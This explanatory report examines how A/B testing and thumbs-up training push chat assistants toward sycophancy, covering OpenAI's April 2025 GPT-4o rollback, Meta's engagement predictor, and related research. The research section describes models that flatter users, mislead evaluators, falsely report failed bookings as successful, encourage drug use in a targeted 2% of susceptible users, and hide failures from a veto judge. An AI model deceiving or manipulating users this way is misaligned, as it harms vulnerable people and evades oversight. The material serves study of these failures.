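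A company can release a model that users prefer without knowing exactly what they prefer about it. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update to GPT-4o that users "tend to prefer", based on experiments and user comments. OpenAI said it would have liked to explain exactly how the replies differed, but was still researching how to measure and describe such changes.

A simple calculation shows how quickly an unwanted quality can build up. Suppose a company makes ten candidates that are equally good on average and differ only by chance. If their scores on the chosen metric follow a normal distribution, the best of the ten will lie, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with the metric. The winner's expected flattery is then

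0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46

standard deviations above the candidates' average. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of candidates, with all results in standard deviations.

| Candidates per release | Winner's average lead on the metric | Flattery added by one release | Flattery added by five releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 2.31 |
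| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 3.76 |

With ten candidates per release, the fifth winner would be more flattering than about 99% of candidates made with the original recipe. Each winner would be only somewhat more flattering than the model it replaced, so no single release would look alarming.

The correlation of 0.3 is invented. The last column also assumes that each new batch centres on the previous winner and varies as much as the first, and that the correlation stays the same. Users may tire of flattery as it grows, which would slow or reverse the drift. The calculation also assumes that the test measures the metric perfectly. If half the variation in the results were due to chance, each release would add about 0.33 standard deviations of flattery instead of 0.46.

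The same arithmetic applies to good qualities. If accuracy had a correlation of 0.5 with the metric, each release would add 0.77 standard deviations of accuracy, so the assistant would become more accurate faster than it became more flattering. That is a fair defence of A/B testing, but a company that looks only at the metric won't know how much of its rise came from each quality.

Selection also optimises more weakly than reinforcement learning. Deciding whether to release an update yields one bit of information, and choosing among ten candidates yields at most 3.3 bits, whereas reinforcement learning uses a separate score for each of many thousands of replies. A/B tests alone would therefore take many releases to change an assistant much. They matter more when the candidates have already been trained on user signals. If users' liking for praise has shaped the reward, testing which version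 similar users like is not an independent check.

### What a short test leaves out

Companies rarely run these tests for long. Meta ran seven-day tests on both its role-play characters and the assistant in its later work on predicting engagement. A seven-day test would have ended well before the café owner lost her savings.

Harm to a small number of people is hard to detect even if the harm is immediate. Suppose 40% of users return on a given day and 100,000 people receive each version. Two identical versions could differ by 0.4 percentage points by chance. If the new version drove away one user in a thousand, the return rate would fall by at most 0.1 points. The company would need about 1.8 million people in each group for a difference that small to exceed the usual margin of error.

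Some people who come to harm use the product more, which raises average use in an A/B test and makes the new version look better. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes people whose false beliefs ChatGPT encouraged in the spring and summer of 2025, and who used it for many hours every day.

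A test based on users' reactions will probably also give speed too much weight, because users notice a shorter wait at once but may not find out for years that an answer about a pension was slightly worse. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at its standard setting because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The company says it uses experiments to balance speed against answer quality.

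### Meta's offline predictor of engagement

Teams also produce far more candidates than they can A/B test, because each test occupies part of the company's traffic for days. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tried to predict A/B test results for one of its assistants before any user saw the new version.

The team trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours of the current one ending. Each candidate model then answered the same 4,832 prompts, taken from real conversations. The classifier scored the replies, and the team compared the candidate's average score with that of the version it might replace.

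The team used past experiments to derive a formula that converts a difference in six-hour scores into a forecast of engagement over a week. The formula is a weighted sum of four quantities, including the difference in classifier scores and whether the candidate is in a higher, lower or equal tier of model capability. The team withheld the weights and did not identify the other two quantities, although the supplement mentions measurements of formatting and output length.

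The team then fixed the formula and tried it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The predictor made a call only when it was reasonably sure that engagement would rise or fall. If it made P calls, C of which were correct, and engagement really did change significantly in O comparisons, its F1 score is

F1 = 2C / (P + O)

F1 falls when the predictor raises false alarms and when it misses real changes. The calibrated predictor predicted a change 75 times and was right 58 times, while 68 comparisons showed a significant change. Its F1 is therefore (2 × 58) / (75 + 68), or 81.1%.

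| Comparisons | Predictor | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Calibrated | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 between tiers | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| 35 between tiers | Calibrated | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 within a tier | Calibrated | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

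Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers, where the classifier got the direction wrong in 31 of its 32 calls and the tier information corrected it. Within a tier, calibration added only 3.7 points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Meta mainly uses the predictor to choose among training checkpoints and system prompts, which are usually in the same tier. The predictor is a moderately good guide for those choices, but less accurate than the headline figure of 81.1% suggests.

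The reversal between tiers also suggests that quick signals can mislead, since a version that looked better at bringing people back within six hours tended to do worse on engagement over a week. This may be because weaker models leave problems unsolved and people soon return to try again, but Li and colleagues do not report which tier the classifier favoured.

Such a predictor's accuracy measures how well it agrees with A/B tests, not whether users benefit. If users return more often to a flattering version, a perfect predictor will recommend that version. Li and colleagues state that engagement is not user welfare. They want people to review the predictions, and they want launch decisions to be based on randomised experiments.

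Prediction also strengthens selection by letting a team compare more candidates. In the earlier example, going from ten candidates to a hundred raised the flattery added by each release from 0.46 to 0.75 standard deviations. A real predictor would add less than that because it makes mistakes, but it takes so little compute that a team could compare thousands of candidates.

### The April 2025 update

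OpenAI published two statements about the GPT-4o update within about a week of its release. Employees later gave reporters a fuller and less favorable account, which matches OpenAI's in outline but differs on what the company knew before the launch.

#### OpenAI's account

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and that this probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

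Changes that each pass testing on their own can still fail in combination. As an invented example, suppose a flattering reply scores 1.5 points below a candid one under the old training, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.6 points. With any one change, the flattering reply is still 0.9 points behind, but with all three it is 0.3 points ahead. OpenAI did not publish its real reward weights. It also did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery those ratings caused.

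The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had no release test for sycophancy at the time, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

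OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few experts' unease. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. In its release notes, OpenAI described subtle changes that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

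Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two statements, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That might help with flattery that users grow tired of, but it would do less about flattery they keep enjoying, since their long-term satisfaction could stay high too.

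#### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used its product. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial at the time, because researchers had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, they write, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

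For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They picked the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This closely resembles the example of the ten candidates. The company made several versions, removed those that scored poorly on the qualities it tested for, and favoured the one with the best user metrics. It had no test for flattery, so the first round would not have removed a version for flattering people.

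HH then went to the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member said the group thought HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The reporters write that performance metrics outweighed these concerns in the final decision.

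The experts complained that HH was too eager to keep talking, while OpenAI's release note presented a more proactive model as an improvement. Both may have been describing the same behaviour. A user could experience an extra question at the end of a reply as helpful initiative or as pressure to stay, and an A/B test would record another message either way.

The accounts conflict more directly over whether anyone warned about sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag it, while employees say a team discussed it. These statements could both be accurate if the discussion took place on Slack and never entered the formal test results. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Either way, the people who decided on the release did not treat the concern as a reason to stop it.

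According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams that examined HH after the release concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This explanation is simpler than OpenAI's published one, which blamed several changes, but both include the use of feedback.

#### Why test users and the public disagreed

OpenAI's most vocal users complained as soon as HH came out, even though the update had succeeded with test users a few days earlier. One user jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

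Part of the answer may be that, as at Character.AI, the people who complained online were not typical users. Users in a test also see only their own conversations. Someone told that their plan is brilliant may well believe it, but the compliment means less when thousands of other people report getting the same one. An A/B test cannot measure that effect because only a small number of users have the new version.

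Neither account reports that usage fell while HH was available. The average user may have kept liking it, in which case a longer A/B test would have given the same result. OpenAI noticed the problem because it listened to people who complained in public.

### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI said the rollback returned users to a version with more balanced behaviour. That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. Shortly after the episode, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its improvements in maths, science and coding.

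A company that bundles changes into one model has to accept or reject them together. GG's extra flattery came with its better code, so removing the flattery meant giving up the better code or retraining. Bundling also makes it harder to tell from return visits which changes users liked. A programmer who came back to GG every day may have put up with the compliments for the sake of the code, but the company would have counted each visit in favour of the whole model.

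An A/B test would not have revealed GG's flattery either, because it only compares one version with another. If the current model already flatters people, a new one that flatters them equally will show no difference. A company can detect gradual drift only by comparing new versions with a much older one or by measuring flattery directly.

GPT-4o had also been trained on user signals before the April update. In the Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli, people involved in the training say that GPT-4o had learned from the choices users made when ChatGPT showed them two replies. The company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Its success with users led engineers to keep relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Early versions trained heavily in this way were more popular but showed little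 improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

### Promises, colder models and a growth target

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a launch even if the A/B results looked good, and that in some cases volunteers would try a version early and comment on it. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to find it subtle, but it no longer considered any launch small.

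A month later, the company withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The company had no comparable measure of flattery in April.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside experts judged it safer. But some users found it cold and said losing GPT-4o felt like losing a friend. OpenAI had planned to remove GPT-4o but reversed that decision within days. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman kept the old model for paying customers and said the company would watch how many people used it.

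In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, according to four employees with access to the company's internal messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he also wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo of goals, which included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

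A company can meet such a target honestly, for example by fixing errors or making the service faster. But the target also gives staff a reason to prefer the version that people return to, which is also why OpenAI chose HH. The new behaviour tests make a difference only if they can stop a candidate that would help the company meet its target. OpenAI's release notes can't show whether the tests do this, because the notes list only released models.

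#### "Better use of user signals"

In December 2025 Altman raised the alert to "code red", the company's highest level. Jacobs's *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* describes a memo that delayed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant. Staff were to concentrate on ChatGPT's personalisation, speed, reliability and ability to handle a wider range of questions.

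*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, says the memo also called for "better use of user signals". According to the report, these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional evaluations, and relying on them had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. It says Altman now believed the company had dealt with the worst effects and could enjoy the benefits. Someone who had worked on the model described the earlier increase in daily active users as a "wow" bump, not merely a statistically significant one.

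That remark comes from an unnamed person and includes no figure, but it helps explain why OpenAI would return to a method that had embarrassed it. The signals seem to have worked very well for increasing use. It was unclear whether the company could get the same growth without the flattery, and the published passages of the memo do not explain how it would tell the two apart.

Tangermann adds in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A company that releases whichever candidate ranks highest there is again selecting for what people like at first sight, and the ranking doesn't depend on whether they come back the next day.

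#### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates this at 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the percentage refers to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, the figure would be 800,000. By then only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so the share among them must have been higher.

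Many of the remaining users were devoted to GPT-4o. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. These users protested online and flooded the chat of a live podcast while Altman was on it, and some tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's developer interface.

Twice in ten months, OpenAI had to decide whose reactions should count because average use and strength of feeling conflicted. HH did well on average while a vocal group hated it, and the last GPT-4o had very few users, some of whom were grieving.

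### Tone and closing offers in 2026

OpenAI has continued to adjust how its models talk, often several times for the same model. An update to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt in January 2026 made the model more conversational, and further changes in February made its tone "more measured and grounded". In May, the company revised GPT-5.5 Instant to sound more natural and write fewer overlong replies. OpenAI said a later revision made the same model "much more fun to talk to", according to Hall in *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here*.

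None of these descriptions mentions flattery, and the 2026 release notes give no sycophancy scores. OpenAI describes its safety testing for big launches in separate documents called system cards, but the release notes do not show whether a friendlier version also agrees with users more. A model can be fun to talk to and still tell people when they are wrong. However, the GPT-4o update showed that a company trying to make a model more enjoyable can also end up making it flatter users.

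Two updates in March 2026 changed how GPT-5.3 Instant continued or ended conversations. On 3 March, OpenAI reduced unnecessary caveats and "dead ends" that interrupted conversation, and said the update directly reflected user feedback. On 16 March, it reduced "teaser-style" phrases such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The first update may have encouraged these phrases, since offering more is an easy way to avoid a dead end, but the notes do not give a cause.

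A closing offer can be useful. If the shop owner had received a working formula, he might have welcomed an offer to add a chart. With a teaser, the assistant holds back something it could have said at once, so the user has to send another message to get it. Both lengthen the conversation, so they would score equally on a count of messages. OpenAI probably gave up some of those messages when it cut the teasers, unless the phrases already irritated users so much that they were leaving.

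## When users approve of answers that do not serve them

Users complain about teasers, so a company can notice and remove them. Harmful answers that please people draw far fewer complaints. It is unclear whether training on approval would add only some flattery or produce an assistant that deceives and manipulates people for good ratings.

### From approval to manipulation

Training makes whatever earns approval more common, and some replies earn approval without doing the user any good. If such replies come up during training and score better than honest help, the assistant will learn to give them, unless something else in the training or testing prevents it. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants it. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on experiments with this problem, describes an incentive to get positive feedback "by any means necessary".

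The premise about training describes how reinforcement learning works. The rest of the argument depends on how often people approve of replies that harm them, whether training leads the model to produce such replies, and whether filters and tests catch the resulting behavior.

Users can approve of a reply that doesn't serve them because they like being agreed with. The café owner could have worked out from her own figures that the rent was too high, but she enjoyed the praise.

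Sometimes the user can't check the answer. The employee who copied a formula that left out December would have rated the answer highly, however honest he was and however long he thought about it.

An assistant can also change what the user wants or believes, and then get approval from the changed person. Suppose a man who is unsure about gambling asks whether online bingo is a harmless way to relax. The assistant talks him into it, he has a good evening, and he thanks it for the advice. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may have come to like gambling. Asking later would have worked better with the café owner, who knew by the end of the lease how the praise had harmed her.

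### Answers that people cannot check

The best evidence on unchecked answers comes from real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

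For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on the public's votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena), which makes the second a user-signal model. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two simplest of about 34 tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only a few simple tests.

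Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more money for correct judgments.

| Change after training | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by evaluators | Up 9.4 points | Up 6.0 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
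| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | Up 18.3 points |

The outputs were correct hardly more often than before. On the reading task, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for the wrong answer. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The programs passed the simple tests but failed others, and they were harder to read.

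People with a few hours to check would have caught more of these errors, and basing the reward on two easy tests encourages programs that pass only easy tests. But few users spend even three minutes checking an answer. The evaluators were paid, screened and rewarded for accuracy, so a company can't solve this problem just by replacing its users with contractors.

### Four settings with simulated users

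Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the whole argument using language models in place of users. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help write roughly 128,000 opening situations across four kinds of conversation.

In therapy talk, users describe a temptation such as drugs, theft or violence and hope for permission. In booking help, users want a table, flight, room or ticket, but the booking tool always fails, and only the assistant sees the error message. In action advice, users are undecided about doing something risky, such as skipping a medicine. If they go ahead, they have a good experience and cheerfully report it in their next message. In political questions, users ask for the assistant's opinion in wording that reveals their own.

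After each reply, a language model playing the user rated it from 1 to 10. The team counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained on only those. They did this because the simulated users were bad at giving thumbs only occasionally, as real users do. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. The updated assistant then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

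The assistant was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the settings.

| Setting | What the assistant learned | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | To encourage the harmful wish | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking help | To say that a failed booking had succeeded | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | To play down the risks so that users went ahead | 8.35 | 9.50 |
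| Political questions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In one conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the assistant called it a great idea. In another, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug wouldn't make a huge difference.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, though nothing in the method searched for them. As with the goodbyes of Meta's assistant, a few slightly more indulgent replies came up by chance, and each round made them more common. The habits also spread between tasks. An assistant trained only on action advice began lying about bookings, and its average rating on booking tasks rose from 2.91 to 7.68. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

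The team also let one assistant write out its reasoning before it replied. With a susceptible user who took methamphetamine, it wrote a plan not to mention the drug's harms and gave the user's own welfare as the reason. When the same user had a more independent character, it wrote a plan to help him stop. Written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces a reply, but a company that checks it for signs of bad intent could instead find apparent concern for the user.

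### Singling out two users in a hundred

Presumably not everyone who confides in a chatbot wants encouragement to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixed population of simulated users. Most now rated good advice highly, and as few as 2% rated encouragement highly. The assistant also received a short profile of each user, like one a memory feature might supply. The profiles described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

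The assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% of users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife asked for help with his anger. The assistant suggested looking for the causes when his profile described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more when it described him as believing the chatbot was infallible.

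The ratings explain why this paid.

| Training in therapy talk | Rating from susceptible users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| With susceptible users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| With 2% susceptible users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

Compared with the untrained assistant, one that encouraged everybody would gain 4.31 points with each susceptible user and lose 5.37 with each of the others. This would raise the average rating only if more than 5.37 / (4.31 + 5.37), or about 55%, of users were susceptible. Similarly, encouraging a single user raises the expected rating if the assistant can tell from the profile that the user is more than 55% likely to be susceptible.

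When only 2% of users are susceptible, it takes strong evidence to raise the probability that a particular user is susceptible to 55%. A trait would have to be about 61 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A profile that openly describes the user as gullible easily meets that standard, but a passing remark about a bad week at work doesn't.

The team also tried weaker clues. In one test, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant picked up the difference faster than it had with the descriptions of character. In another, both groups opened with the same message, so the assistant had to learn from the user's reply. In the tests with the faintest clues, it behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. However, half of the users in these tests were susceptible, so the assistant needed much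 less evidence to treat a user as susceptible. The experiments show that it can target a 2% minority when users are plainly labeled, and that it can target users from faint clues when half are susceptible, but not that it can target a 2% minority from faint clues.

#### Why an average hides it

Suppose an assistant manipulates people in 80% of its conversations with susceptible users, who make up 2% of all users, and never does so with anyone else. Then

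0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016

so 1.6% of all conversations involve manipulation. A company that accepts a problem rate of up to 2% would release this assistant.

The true rate of manipulation is also hard to measure. Say an automatic judge catches every manipulative conversation but wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. In a random sample of 500, it would flag about 15 conversations from a harmless assistant and 23 from the manipulative one, a gap that could easily be chance. If the company tested only susceptible users, ten conversations would probably be enough to tell the two assistants apart.

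Average ratings would also look reassuring. In the experiment with 2% susceptible users, the average rating across all users rose from 6.74 before training to 7.13 afterwards, according to the table. Nearly 90% of that rise came from ordinary users, who liked the new replies better.

### Vetoes and added safety data

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using public datasets of human preferences about harmful and harmless replies. Even when these datasets made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, though they improved the assistant's results on public tests.

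| Public test (lower is better) | Before training | All users susceptible | 2% susceptible | With safety data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to users on quiz questions | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Slanting feedback on users' work | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Toxic text | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

On these tests, the assistant that targeted 2% of users did no worse than the original Llama, and the one with added safety data did much better than either. The tests consist of quiz questions, pieces of work to assess and unfinished sentences. None includes a lonely man with a gambling habit who asks for permission to gamble, so an assistant can learn to pass them and still encourage him.

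The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. These often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the strict scale and the negative examples did not add together when the team combined them.

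In booking help, the veto stopped the assistant from lying but led it to hide failures in a way that was harder to spot. In one example, the booking system failed when a user wanted a film festival pass and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. Without a veto, the trained assistant invented dates and a price of $50. When a veto was used, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film before committing to a weekend, but didn't mention that the booking system had failed.

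A veto removes examples but doesn't change the ratings. Users still gave low ratings to an assistant that admitted the booking had failed, and the judge removed the conversations in which it lied. The best-rated conversations left were those in which the assistant had avoided the subject, so training made avoidance more common. The team had told the judge that users couldn't see the error messages and that hiding them was deception, but the judge still missed the gentle discouragement.

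The judge did better in therapy talk and political questions, where most of the examples it let through were harmless or borderline. The assistant still became consistently harmful. It apparently learned from the borderline examples that sympathy for the user's wish generally earns approval, and took this further than any example it had seen. When a truck driver said that cigarettes kept him alert at night, the assistant told him that smoking was a necessity in his job.

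### The objection that nobody real was involved

In these experiments, the researchers decided what users would reward. They instructed the simulated users in therapy conversations to like encouragement, made the booking tool fail every time, and arranged for reckless decisions to turn out pleasantly. The experiments therefore show that if some people approve of harmful replies, ordinary training on thumbs-up ratings can teach a safety-trained model to exploit that approval, but they can't show how many people approve of such replies. Williams and colleagues accept this limit and say that only trials in real use could establish how common the behaviour is.

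They also expect many real people to prefer a hard truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. But they argue that a small minority is enough, which is why the 2% result matters so much to their case. They add that real users may be easier to exploit than the paid evaluators whom Wen and colleagues' models misled, because an assistant usually knows nothing about an evaluator but may know a great deal about a user.

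Companies also differ from the experimenters in giving user signals limited weight alongside other rewards, as Meta did with hearts, which should reduce the harm. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 shows that this safeguard can fail, but that model flattered people broadly. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters who investigated it described different behaviour toward a small group of susceptible users, like the 2% in the experiments. No published study has found a commercial assistant that learned such behaviour from thumbs-up, but this is weak reassurance because averages would easily obscure it.

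### Flattering advice and real quarrels

Psychological experiments can test the part of the argument that Williams and colleagues had to assume. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how people respond when an assistant takes their side in a quarrel.

Researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorse users' actions. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in a collection of statements about lying, forgery and other harmful conduct.

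The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds of chat discussing a conflict from their own lives with an assistant set up to either endorse or criticise their actions. All ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

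| Effect of the endorsing assistant, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Wish to use the assistant again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

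People also trusted the endorsing assistant's competence and honesty more, and often described it as objective or fair. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

A 2025 preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reported the two experiments in the table with the same main results. The journal version adds an experiment in which 801 people read identical replies that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement swayed them just as much. Telling users they are talking to an AI may therefore do little to protect them.

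A reply can score higher on quality, trust and intention to return while making people less willing to apologise. A company that used any of those three ratings to choose between the two assistants would have picked the endorsing one.

The experiments compared an endorsing assistant with a disapproving one. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the gap could come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from endorsement changing their views. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts don't have this problem if one accepts the forum's verdicts, which reflect the views of Reddit's users.

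Participants also talked with an assistant once and reported what they intended to do, so these results don't show whether such effects fade or build up over weeks.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude to grade about 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The paper calls these effects disempowerment. Because the researchers could see only the conversations, they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than the harm itself.

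Severe cases were rare. The ratings come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the conversation could distort | Example | Severe cases | Share of thumbs-up | Share if the user seemed to have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the user is under surveillance | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
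| Value judgments | Claude declares a partner toxic | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Claude writes every message to a romantic interest | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Some people who had sent a message Claude wrote later said it "wasn't me" and rated the conversation lower, while people who had adopted a false belief continued to approve of their conversations. This fits the distinction between pleasing someone and changing them. Users who still have their old values can recognise a mistake later, but users who now hold the false belief have no reason to complain.

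However, part of the drop in ratings comes from the method. The researchers often identified affected users by their expressions of regret, and people who express regret are bound to give worse ratings. Other users may have regretted a message without telling Claude.

The grades are also rough. Claude's grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a conversation that a person would call mild could count as moderate. The study also doesn't show that users liked these conversations because of the risk. Somebody who asks for a tactful message to a sister and gets one may just be pleased with the message. The study had no second version of each conversation without the disempowering part, so the comparison can't separate that part's effect on users' approval from the effect of the rest of the conversation.

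The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% in software development, the largest category. A company that tuned an assistant mainly on programmers' ratings would encounter this problem much less often than one that tuned it on conversations about break-ups.

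The researchers also tested whether an ordinary reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, would do better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt the assistant into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. The reward model didn't favor such replies, as users apparently did, but it didn't make them less common either.

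### The case for trusting users

Anthropic stresses in its summary of the study that Claude seldom pushed people in a particular direction. People asked it what to do and for the exact words to use, and they accepted its answers. That can be a problem, but it can also be a reasonable way to use an assistant. *Who's in Charge?* itself says that deferring to someone else isn't always harmful. A man who doesn't know how to write to a landlord may be right to send a letter as drafted, and he is the best judge of whether it served him.

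Outsiders are often poor at guessing what users need. In the study of travel and meal plans, language-model judges that knew nothing about a person barely predicted that person's ratings. A contractor who marks down a reply as too encouraging may not know that the user has already heard every objection from her family and decided to go ahead. A company that overrules her thumbs-up is replacing her idea of what is good for her with its own, and it needs a better reason for doing so than a general suspicion of pleasant replies.

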